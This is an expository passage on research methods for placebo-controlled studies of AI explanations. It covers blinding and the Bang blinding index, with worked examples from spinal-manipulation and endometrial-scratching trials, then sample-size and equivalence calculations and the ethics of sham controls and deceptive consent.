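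When every available control has a flaw, it makes sense to use two with different flaws. For example, a tautology can't mislead people but is easy to dismiss, and a shuffled explanation is more convincing but false. If the real explanation beats both controls and a condition with no explanation, neither flaw is likely to account for the whole gain. If it beats only the shuffled explanation, the simplest interpretation is that the shuffled explanation did harm.

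## Whether participants and researchers can be blinded

A placebo explanation controls for expectation only as long as participants think it might be real. Researchers can also bias a study, for example by giving more encouragement to the participants they hope will do well. To prevent both problems, researchers can try to blind the participants, the person who gives the instructions, the scorer and the analyst.

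### Who can be blinded

In an explanation study, software can do most of the staff's work. A website can assign people at random, show everyone the same instructions and score each prediction against the model's recorded output. The Social Security experiment ran on a website from the consent form to the final survey, so nobody had a chance to encourage one group more than another. Surgical trials, by contrast, depend on staff to keep each patient's assignment secret, because the surgeon has to know which operation to perform.

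Researchers need a human scorer if participants describe in their own words how the model works. Those answers may quote the explanation, which would reveal the participant's group, so a colleague should remove the quotations before scoring. The analyst can work with coded groups until the analysis is finished, as the FIDELITY committee did and *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* recommends. The data may still reveal the groups. For example, a column for seconds spent reading the explanation will be empty for participants who had none.

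The researcher who writes the placebo cannot be blind to it. If they hope the real method will do better, they may unintentionally write a weak placebo, so it helps to have an outsider write or check it.

Participants are the hardest to blind. Doctors in the ablation trials could sedate their patients, but participants in explanation studies have to read the explanations. Researchers can still hide what they are comparing. For example, Pafla and colleagues told all participants that the explanations came from an AI, even when people had written them, and revealed the truth afterwards.

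### What gives the condition away

Participants can recognize a placebo explanation that makes no sense. In their review of explainability papers, Suh and colleagues found studies that asked people to choose between the researchers' method and a clearly worse explanation, one with grammatical errors or flawed logic. Participants in such a study can easily tell which answer the researchers want.

Participants can also work out the conditions when they see more than one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), some participants saw a different type of explanation in each half of the study, then compared the two. This is a sensible way to learn which type people prefer, but it draws attention to the difference between them. In *CoAX* (2026), participants had two sessions with different conditions. The researchers never put the no-explanation condition second, because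 participants might have used what they had learned from explanations in the first session. This order prevents that carryover, but participants still know when they have an explanation.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call their study of Shapley values "blinded", but each analyst reviewed some cases with an explanation and some without, so the analysts could be blinded only to which of the eight formulas had produced a chart. The charts' identical layout probably helped conceal the formula, but the paper reports no check of whether analysts could guess it.

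Recruitment text can reveal the condition. An advertisement for "a study of a new way to explain AI" lets people in the no-explanation group infer that they are missing something. In a trial of spinal manipulation, Muñoz Laguna, Kurmann and colleagues (2025, *Which treatment do you believe you received?*) avoided the word "sham" and told people that the study would find out whether two treatments were "practical and acceptable", and that the control treatment was "not known to have a benefit". Pafla and colleagues similarly introduced their AI in a neutral tone. Neutral wording may not be enough, though, since many participants in the letter experiment by Kloft and colleagues expected the fake AI to help even after reading that it would make them perform worse.

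Experts may recognise a fake explanation because they know how the method works. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed baseline, so someone who knows the baseline could add up a chart's bars and notice that random weights give the wrong total. Shuffled weights would pass this test because their sum is unchanged. In the Shapley study, 25 of the 37 participants already knew about Shapley values.

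However, expertise does not always help people guess what has been hidden from them. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) analyse guesses from several blinded experiments. In one, renowned soloists tried to tell new violins from old ones and were right 33 times, wrong 31 times and unsure five times. In another, cardiologists judged whether an initial interpretation came from an AI or from a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans. They were right 32% of the time, wrong 24% of the time and unsure the rest of the time. A realistic placebo may therefore be possible even for expert participants.

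### Scoring the guesses

Once participants have guessed which version they received, the Bang blinding index for one group is

(right guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the group.

"Everyone" includes people who answer "don't know". In this invented example, each group has 100 people.

| Group | Guess real | Guess placebo | Don't know | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real explanation | 60 | 20 | 20 | (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40 |
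| Placebo explanation | 55 | 25 | 20 | (25 − 55) / 100 = −0.30 |

In the placebo group, 55% of people also thought they had the real explanation, so most people evidently guess "real" whatever they see. The real group's index of 0.40 may reflect this tendency rather than an ability to detect the truth. If 60 people in the placebo group had correctly guessed "placebo" and 20 had guessed "real", both indices would be 0.40 and blinding would have failed. The real group's index is the same in both cases, so it means little without the placebo group's index.

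Statisticians call the pattern in the table "wishful thinking". *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios* (Bang, 2016) used simulations to compare how much different patterns of belief bias a trial's result. The bias was smallest when people guessed at random or when both groups tended to think they had the real treatment. Beliefs equally common in both groups largely cancel out of the comparison.

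Adding the two indices gives a rough measure for the whole study. Here the sum is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.23. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang discuss a more extreme case, an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. So many of the sham group also guessed "real" that their index was −0.81, which made the sum only 0.19.

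Some researchers call blinding adequate if a group's index is between −0.3 and 0.3, and others use −0.2 and 0.2. These cutoffs are arbitrary, and the real group in the invented example would fail both. Reporting the counts is more useful, because an index of zero can mean that everyone was unsure or that half the group was confidently right and half confidently wrong.

### Blinding in three recent studies

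Medical researchers recently used the index to check blinding for two physical treatments, spinal manipulation and endometrial scratching.

| Study | Real treatment | Placebo treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal manipulation, Zurich, first visit | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Spinal manipulation, near Madrid, four weeks | 0.55 | −0.43 |
| Endometrial scratching | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The real groups have almost the same index in all three, but the placebo groups differ sharply.

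Before running a larger study, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues tested in the Zurich trial whether they could blind participants. They randomly assigned 81 adults to real or placebo manipulation. The real manipulation included quick thrusts to the spine, while the placebo used slow pushes on the buttocks and shoulder blades and a light touch on the lower back. People in both groups guessed correctly which treatment they had received more often than not. A week later, after a second session, the blinding indices were slightly lower, at 0.36 and 0.29.

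The staff who measured how far participants could bend did not know who had received which treatment. Their blinding indices were between −0.12 and 0.08, mainly because they usually answered "don't know", as they did for 64 of 80 participants at the second visit. Blinding these staff was therefore much easier than blinding the participants.

The Spanish trial gave 98 people with chronic back pain 12 sessions of real or placebo manipulation, and its placebo also used slow pushes on the buttocks. In *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, Gevers-Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the patients' beliefs about which treatment they had received. After four weeks, 38 of 49 patients in the real group and 35 of 49 in the placebo group thought they had received real treatment, so they had evidently not learned to tell the two apart.

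It is unclear why such similar placebos were so much more convincing in Spain. Only 12.7% of the Spanish patients had previously had spinal manipulation, compared with 51% of the Zurich participants, but in Zurich, those who had were no better at recognising the placebo, and perhaps worse. The Spanish researchers also asked a different question, which offered only "yes" or "no". When they instead asked patients to rate their certainty, and gave less weight to uncertain answers, the indices after four weeks were 0.32 and −0.33.

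Endometrial scratching is a fertility procedure in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the womb and removes a little of the lining. In the sham procedure, the doctor moved the tube about in the vagina without entering the womb. Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, asked 278 women in two trials to guess which procedure they had received. Overall, 161 were right, 58 were wrong and 59 did not know. (The paper's summary gives these as 56%, 32% and 21%, which add up to 109%, but its table of guesses supports 58%, 21% and 21%.)

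The sham hurt much less than the real procedure, with average pain scores of 1.4 and 4.5 out of 10. Bleeding the next day was also less common, at 16% against 67%. Of the women who correctly guessed that they had been scratched and gave a reason, 64% mentioned the pain. A more painful sham might have blinded participants better, but the researchers did not want to risk injuring the lining of the womb, because that would have given the control group part of the real treatment. Placebo explanations involve the same trade-off, because making them more like real explanations may improve blinding but also give them some of the same effects.

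Guessing correctly did not seem to change how the women behaved. The timing of intercourse, for example, was similar in the two groups. These data came from the women's own diaries, so they are not conclusive, but they suggest that failed blinding does not always bias a result.

### Early and late guesses

Researchers disagree about when to ask participants which group they think they are in. Asking early may miss people who work out their group later, but late answers may reflect how well the treatment worked, because people who feel better tend to conclude that they had the real treatment.

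The Spanish trial illustrates the problem with late guesses. The table shows average pain after four weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the number of patients in brackets.

| What patients believed | Real treatment | Placebo treatment |
|---|---|---|
| They had the real treatment | 15.5 (38) | 22.5 (35) |
| They had the placebo | 19.5 (11) | 42.4 (14) |

Gevers-Montoro and colleagues report a treatment effect of 26.9 points among patients who guessed their treatment correctly and 3.0 among those who guessed wrongly. But among patients who guessed correctly, the treatment and placebo groups differed in belief as well as treatment. Comparing patients with the same belief gives differences of 7.0 points among those who thought they had the real treatment and 22.9 among those who thought they had the placebo.

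Neither comparison shows that belief reduced pain. Patients who were still in pain after 12 sessions had good reason to suspect they had received a placebo. In the placebo group, the index was −0.82 among patients whose pain had fallen by at least 25 points and −0.08 among the rest. The researchers acknowledge they cannot tell whether the belief or the improvement came first. But improvement over the four weeks cannot fully explain the patients' belief, because 40 of the 49 placebo patients already thought they had the real treatment immediately after the first session.

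Lensen and colleagues tested the effect of timing by randomly assigning women to guess their group soon after the procedure or about three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant. The indices for early guesses were 0.60 for scratching and 0.19 for the sham, and those for late guesses were 0.41 and 0.27. The differences between early and late guesses could be due to chance. Of the women who guessed early and were asked again later, 75% gave the same answer.

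Pregnancy still seemed to influence the late guesses. All nine women who became pregnant after scratching guessed that they had been scratched, compared with 29 of the 57 who did not. Five of the eight who became pregnant after the sham also guessed scratching. The trials found no evidence that scratching improved the chance of pregnancy, so these women apparently credited the procedure with pregnancies it had not caused.

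The same thing could happen in an explanation study that tells people how well they are doing. Suppose nobody can tell the real and placebo explanations apart by reading them, but 80% of the real group and 50% of the placebo group get good scores. If everyone with a good score guesses "real" and everyone else guesses "placebo", the indices will be 0.60 and 0, and blinding will seem to have failed only because the explanations worked.

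It therefore makes sense to ask after people have read one or two explanations but before they receive any feedback. Asking this early will miss flaws that become obvious with use, such as the repeated sentence that students noticed on the mathematics website. Asking everyone twice could catch those flaws, but the first question may encourage people to look for clues. Researchers could instead ask a randomly chosen half of the participants early and the other half late.

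Even an early guess does not completely separate recognition from benefit, because a reader who notices that an explanation is informative has recognised the real one and has probably begun to learn from it. Asking participants to explain their guess can help. "It kept repeating itself" suggests a poor placebo, while "I was getting them right" suggests an effect on performance. Some reasons are puzzling, though. In *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, one patient who received the real treatment guessed that they were in the control group because the sessions had included as much massage and discussion as they expected.

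CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials, no longer recommends reporting tests of blinding. Lensen and colleagues explain that what matters is whether people's beliefs change their behaviour, not whether they can guess their group. This is a good argument against judging a study's validity by a blinding index, but a weaker one against asking participants which group they think they are in, since the extra question takes only a few seconds in an online study.

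### Asking how much help people expect

A participant can believe an explanation is real and still expect little help from it. Researchers therefore need to measure expected benefit separately, especially if they use the active comparisons that Boot and colleagues criticised for creating unequal expectations.

In the Zurich trial, participants rated how much improvement they would expect if they had pain and received their assigned treatment for eight weeks. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average was 6.17 for real manipulation and 4.84 for the placebo. But they answered at the second visit, so their experience of the treatment may have influenced their ratings. In the Spanish trial, participants reported their expectations at the start, and the averages were almost identical in the two groups. This does not show whether the treatments later created different expectations.

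In an explanation study, the best time to ask is after people have read the instructions and seen a sample explanation, but before the scored task. The question should use the same units as the outcome, for example:

- "How many of the next 20 answers do you expect to predict correctly?"
- "How many would you expect to predict correctly without the explanations?"

If a participant expects to make 15 correct predictions with the explanations and 12 without them, they expect the explanations to add three. After the task, the researcher can ask participants how many predictions they think they got right and how many they would have got right without the explanations. Kosch and colleagues asked similar questions before and after the word puzzles.

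Asking participants what benefit they expect may itself create an expectation. *WebXAII* (2025), which presents free software for running explanation studies online, cites advice to measure the effects of explanations indirectly so that the measurement does not change how people behave. Researchers can test whether the question changes behavior by asking it of a random half of each group and comparing the two halves' accuracy.

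### What explanation studies report

Most medical trials never measure the quality of their blinding, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. Explanation studies seem to do no better, even when they include a placebo. In the Social Security experiment, Shymanski and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were and how well the assistant had explained things, but not whether they thought their explanations were real. Their chess study ended with a similar survey.

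This makes some of their results harder to interpret. If the Social Security placebo did increase errors, participants may have recognised the explanations as empty and been annoyed, or they may have trusted the explanations and learned less. Asking participants what they thought they had received would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

The most useful data to publish would be the number of people in each group who answered "real", "placebo" and "don't know", along with the wording and timing of the question. Researchers should also report how much help each group expected before starting the scored task. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang note that trial reports often omit the counts needed to calculate a blinding index and that authors cannot always supply them later.

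Readers could use the counts to estimate how much unequal beliefs might have affected the result. Suppose that believing an explanation is real raises accuracy by 5 points, the same as the effect of promising help to the placebo group in the earlier invented example. If 60% of the real group and 55% of the placebo group guess "real", the difference in belief adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 points to the accuracy gap between the groups. If the figures are 60% and 20%, it adds 0.40 × 5 = 2 points, which could account for the whole 2-point advantage of real explanations over placebos in that example.

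Researchers cannot estimate the 5-point figure from participants' guesses, because people who guess "real" may differ from the others in skill or attention. Estimating it requires an experiment with a balanced placebo design.

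## Planning a study with several control groups

Researchers who want to compare an explanation method with several controls should decide exactly what they are claiming before they choose the groups. Suppose the question is whether saliency maps help people predict if a classifier like the one Colin and colleagues used will label a photograph "husky" or "wolf". Participants study 20 photographs with the classifier's labels, then predict its labels for 10 new ones.

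The claim might be that studying the maps helps people predict this classifier's labels because the maps show what it relied on. The main outcome is the percentage of new photographs for which a participant predicts the label correctly. The researchers randomly assign people to four groups, which differ only in what appears beside each photograph during the study phase.

| Group | Beside each photograph | Question answered by comparing real maps with this group |
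|---|---|---|
| No explanation | A plain copy of the photograph | Do the maps help at all? |
| Placebo | A map of eye-catching areas, made without the classifier | Does the information about the classifier help? |
| Model confidence | A figure such as "87% confident" | Do maps help more than a number the classifier already produces? |
| Real map | The saliency map | |

Researchers should claim success only if participants do better with real explanation maps than with either the placebo or no explanation. If the real maps beat only the placebo, the placebo may just have misled people. If they beat only the no-explanation condition, the improvement may come from seeing any explanation at all, regardless of its content.

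The researchers could also use two kinds of placebo, as *The As-If Machine* (2026) did when it tested an AI tool for writing personal stories about policy risks. Its placebo groups used the same tool to write about an unrelated event, either meeting a celebrity or having sounds turn into colours.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar study without a placebo. The 64 participants saw example photographs with saliency maps, with the classifier's scores, with both or with neither. They then predicted whether the classifier would recognise the cat or horse in 14 new photographs. People who had seen maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. Seeing the scores made no significant difference. The 5.6-point gain from maps has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so the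 true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points.

### Keeping the test fair

No participant should see a saliency map during the test. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people chose which of two labels an AI had given a photograph, and some saw a saliency map of that photograph. This is a reasonable way to study how people read maps, but a map that highlights a sofa may reveal that the answer is "sofa".

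The classifier should be right on half of the test items, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Participants in the cat-and-horse study expected the classifier to be right 67% of the time, although it was right on only 43% of the photographs. They correctly predicted 79% of its successes but only about 42% of its errors, so researchers should report prediction accuracy separately for successes and errors.

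Instructions should be the same for everyone and not make the no-explanation group feel deprived. Colin and colleagues had all participants practise with maps before random assignment, and their instructions mentioned a condition with explanations, so people in the no-explanation group knew that others were getting help they were not. Practising with plain photographs would avoid this.

Study time can also differ between groups. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, participants took an average of 155 seconds on the leaf photographs with one explanation method and 269 with another. Allowing exactly 15 seconds per photograph would remove this difference, although people with a map would have less time to look at the photograph itself. The plain copy shown to the no-explanation group keeps the layout the same across groups.

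Bonuses for correct answers give participants a reason to try, but they can leave some groups paid less than others. Alqaraawi and colleagues paid £8 plus 50p for each correct prediction. With that bonus, a placebo that lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points would cost the average participant 50p over 10 predictions. Researchers can top up the lower-paid groups afterwards.

### How many people the study needs

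A standard formula gives the number of judgments each group needs:

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

- *n* is the number of independent judgments per group.
- *d* is the smallest difference in accuracy the researchers want to detect, so 10 points is 0.10.
- *p* is the expected accuracy, averaged over the two groups. The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much right-or-wrong judgments vary. It is largest when *p* is 0.5, which Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, recommends as the cautious choice when nobody knows what to expect.
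- The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.
- 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference.
- 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

For a 10-point difference, *n* = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 392. For a 5-point difference, *n* is 1,568, because halving *d* quadruples the required sample.

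Ten judgments from one person give less information than one judgment from each of ten people, because someone who understands the classifier tends to be right repeatedly. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. To allow for it, researchers multiply *n* by the design effect, 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of judgments per person. With a correlation of 0.1 and 10 judgments each, the design effect is 1.9. Each group then needs 392 × 1.9 / 10, or about 75 people, to detect a 10-point difference, and about 298 to detect a 5-point difference. The four groups together need about 300 people for the 10-point difference and 1,192 for the 5-point difference.

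The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations are between 0 and 0.20 in studies that randomise whole groups of people. Over that range, the sample needed for a 5-point difference goes from 157 to 440 people per group.

A pilot can narrow this down. In the cat-and-horse study, participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. With that figure, the formula for comparing averages in *Statistical primer* gives 2 × 11² × 7.84 / 5², or about 76 people per group, each making 14 predictions. That is far fewer than the 258 implied by a correlation of 0.1, but it is probably too low because the formula ignores the possibility that maps help more on some photographs than on others.

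Comparing real maps with the placebo usually requires a larger sample than comparing them with no explanation, because the placebo may produce part of the same benefit. The exception is a placebo that does harm. In the earlier invented example, real explanations beat no explanation by 8 points and the placebo by 2. Under the same assumptions as before, detecting the 8-point difference takes 117 people per group, and detecting the 2-point difference takes 1,862.

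Few researchers can recruit thousands of people for each group, so most may have to accept a study that can't detect an advantage over the placebo smaller than 5 points. They can save money by making the no-explanation group smaller. With 298 people in the real-map group and 100 in the no-explanation group, the study could still detect a difference of about 7 points.

### Analysing the results

The sample size formula allows for differences between people but not between photographs. If all 1,192 participants judge the same 10 photographs, the researchers will learn a lot about those 10 and much less about photographs in general. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* makes this point about reasoning puzzles, where researchers want to draw conclusions about all puzzles of a certain kind. It is better to choose each person's test photographs at random from a large pool.

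A mixed-effects model estimates how much each type of explanation changes the odds of a correct prediction, while accounting for differences in people's skill and the photographs' difficulty. It should also let the effect of the maps vary between photographs, since maps may help only when there is snow in the background.

Items can differ greatly in difficulty. Lukassen and colleagues fitted such a model to their placebo experiment, in which language models judged 60 forecasts. They estimated that a judge with a 50% chance of being right about an average forecast would have a 92% chance of being right about one that was one standard deviation easier.

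Simple formulas do not cover such models well. Stevenson recommends simulation for complicated designs. The researchers simulate 1,000 datasets with a true 5-point difference, analyse each one as planned and count how often they detect the difference. If they detect it 800 times, the study has 80% power. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, suggest at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 words. That figure may not suit right-or-wrong predictions, but the number of items still matters as well as the number of people.

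Making several comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 19%. The main claim needs no correction, because the researchers will make it only if real maps beat both the placebo and no explanation. For the two secondary comparisons (real maps against confidence, and placebo against no explanation), they could require a p-value below 0.025 instead of 0.05.

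The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can decide whether a result counts as significant. In the Social Security experiment, Shymanski and colleagues used Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing every pair of groups. The difference in errors between real explanations and no explanations had a p-value of 0.073. By a rough calculation, it would have been about 0.03 if this had been the only comparison. Neither figure is wrong, but researchers who choose the correction after seeing the data can choose whether the result is significant.

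Preregistration prevents this. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated plan that includes the main outcome, comparisons, sample size, exclusions and statistical model. They can still depart from the plan if they say so. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) labels all results from one of its four studies exploratory because that study had no registration of its own, even though it repeated an earlier registered design with one change.

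### Showing that there is no useful difference

A non-significant difference between real maps and the placebo would not show that the maps' information is useless. Shymanski and colleagues predicted that placebos would not significantly improve performance, and they found no significant improvement (p = 0.47). But a smaller study would have been even more likely to confirm that prediction.

An equivalence test can support the stronger conclusion that any difference is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. The researchers first choose the smallest difference they would care about, such as 5 points. They use one test to try to reject an advantage of 5 points or more for real maps, and the other to try to reject a disadvantage of 5 points or more. If they can reject both, the true difference is probably between −5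 and 5 points. Running the two tests is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits.

Suppose real maps beat the placebo by 1 point.

| People per group | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | −4.9 to 6.9 | Not significant, but a useful benefit is still possible |
| 298 | −1.9 to 3.9 | Any difference is smaller than 5 points |

An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case. If the true difference is zero, the researchers need about 326 people per group for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, slightly more than they need to detect a real 5-point difference.

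The limits should be based on what matters in practice. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, people with back pain say they feel slightly better when their pain falls by 9 points on a 100-point scale, so researchers can use 9 points as the limit. Explanation studies have no such convention. A company might work out how many extra correct predictions would justify the cost of producing the maps, and use that number as the limit.

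### The case against sham surgery

Participants in the placebo group spend time studying maps that the researchers know are uninformative. Sham surgery raises the same problem much more seriously. *Placebos that harm* (London and Kadane, 2002) objected to a trial of fetal tissue transplants for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons screwed a frame to each sham patient's skull, gave a general anaesthetic and drilled two partial holes, then repeated the procedure later. The patients also took an immune-suppressing drug for six months.

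London and Kadane based their objection on equipoise, the principle that researchers may let chance decide a patient's treatment only when there is genuine doubt about which treatment is better. They added that neither treatment should be worse than an available alternative. Sham surgery seems to fail this condition, because a patient would be better off with ordinary medication alone than with the medication and holes in the skull.

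They also rejected the argument that a placebo effect might make up for the harm. Patients may improve after a sham for other reasons, and may feel worse when they learn that it was not real. Patients' consent is not enough either, because researchers remain responsible for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

London and Kadane would first compare the transplant with ordinary treatment alone. If the transplant did no better, a sham would be unnecessary. If it did better but experts still had credible doubts about whether the tissue was responsible, a sham might be justified.

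This order would spare some patients a pointless operation. But in an open trial where patients rate their own symptoms, even a useless operation may seem to help, so the open trial may only delay the sham-controlled one while more surgeons adopt the operation. Rogers, Hutchison and colleagues argue in *Strengthening the ethical assessment of placebo-controlled surgical trials* (2014) that the harm to future patients also counts. The direct medical costs of arthroscopic partial meniscectomy, the operation tested in FIDELITY, were about $4 billion a year in the United States.

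Andreoletti and Bina (2022), who defend sham surgery in *A defense of surgical procedures regulation*, accept it only when there is genuine uncertainty, some preliminary evidence that the operation works and the lowest possible risk. They also want the sham group to benefit directly in some way, as in FIDELITY, where everyone had a diagnostic examination and an exercise programme. They agree with London and Kadane that the fetal tissue trial was too risky.

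Rogers and colleagues would not allow a sham operation if researchers could use a proven operation as the comparison. They want researchers to consult patients with the condition and to correct the "therapeutic misconception", the belief that everything in a trial is for the participant's benefit. They would also ask anaesthetists and nurses for their agreement, because a sham may require them to deceive patients.

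Consulting patients can reveal how unpopular a sham operation is. Before a trial of spinal surgery, Ho, Mobbs and colleagues surveyed 63 people with the condition being treated (*Challenges of conducting a randomised placebo-controlled trial of spinal surgery*, 2023). Of these, 59 agreed that trials were necessary, but only 10 were willing to join this one. The researchers used the answers to write clearer consent materials, and later made a video showing the difference between the real and sham operations.

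### Misleading heat maps and real patients

The case against sham surgery depends mostly on physical harm. A volunteer who spends five minutes looking at uninformative explanation maps of huskies loses very little, even though they would have been better off in the no-explanation group. Requiring a direct benefit also seems excessive when the risk is this small, and fair pay is probably enough.

Participants can still leave with false beliefs. Someone in the placebo group may conclude that the classifier recognises wolves by their faces when it actually relies on snow. They may also become too trusting or too suspicious of other AI systems. A study that is too small to answer its question wastes participants' time, which is harder to justify if the researchers also deceived them.

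The objections to sham surgery also apply when the participants are clinicians making decisions about patients. If a misleading heat map draws a radiologist's attention away from a tumour, the patient is harmed, and the radiologist cannot consent on the patient's behalf. London and Kadane's argument applies directly, because the patient would be better off if the radiologist saw no map than if the radiologist saw a misleading one.

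Real explanations can also cause harm. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which primary care doctors relied too much on a diagnostic system when it gave them detailed explanations. Müller found that saliency maps led people to agree with an AI's predictions even when the predictions were wrong or uncertain. Including a no-explanation group in a real clinic therefore does not necessarily deny patients anything useful.

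The simplest solution is to have doctors interpret X-rays from old cases where the diagnosis is already known, so that their answers do not affect anyone's treatment. They can do this with real maps, placebo maps, confidence figures or nothing. If real maps do well, a trial in the clinic can compare them with confidence figures and with no explanation, leaving out the placebo. This reverses the order that London and Kadane recommend for surgery, and is possible because placebo maps, unlike sham operations, can be tested on old cases. Researchers should tell doctors who saw placebo maps which ones were false before they return to work, so that they do not apply false lessons to their patients.

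### Telling people or deceiving them

Researchers can warn everyone that some explanations may be uninformative, or tell everyone that the explanations are real and reveal the truth afterwards.

Warning participants that they might get a sham explanation lets them make an informed decision about taking part. Cobb's angina patients could not do this because they did not know they might have a sham operation. But the warning may also change the result, since people might expect less help and skim the maps, or study them more sceptically. As in Moseley's knee trial, the comparison can remain fair while the participants become less like ordinary users.

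Deception preserves the usual expectations, but it requires asking people to consent to something the researchers have misdescribed. It also relies heavily on the debriefing. Some online participants may close the page before they reach it, and others may read the correction and still hold the false belief. People who take part in many online studies may become suspicious, which weakens the deception in later ones.

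Researchers can combine a warning with a debriefing. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, the consent form included a warning that information in the study might be inaccurate. All participants who then talked to an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving.

A similar warning, "Some of the information you see may be inaccurate", would suit the husky-and-wolf study. It is true for all four groups, because the classifier mislabels some photographs. It does not reveal that there is a placebo, and the no-explanation group would not learn from it that others have maps. An ethics committee might reasonably object that people will think the warning refers only to the classifier's mistakes. The more explicit "Some explanations may not show how the AI works" is more honest but more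 likely to change how people read the maps. A pilot could compare people's expectations and accuracy under the two wordings. If the explicit warning makes little difference, there is no good reason to use the vague one.

Whichever wording the researchers choose, they should end the study by showing each person in the placebo group one of the placebo maps beside the real map of the same photograph and explaining what the classifier relied on. They can then ask one more question about how the classifier works, to check that the person no longer believes the false account.
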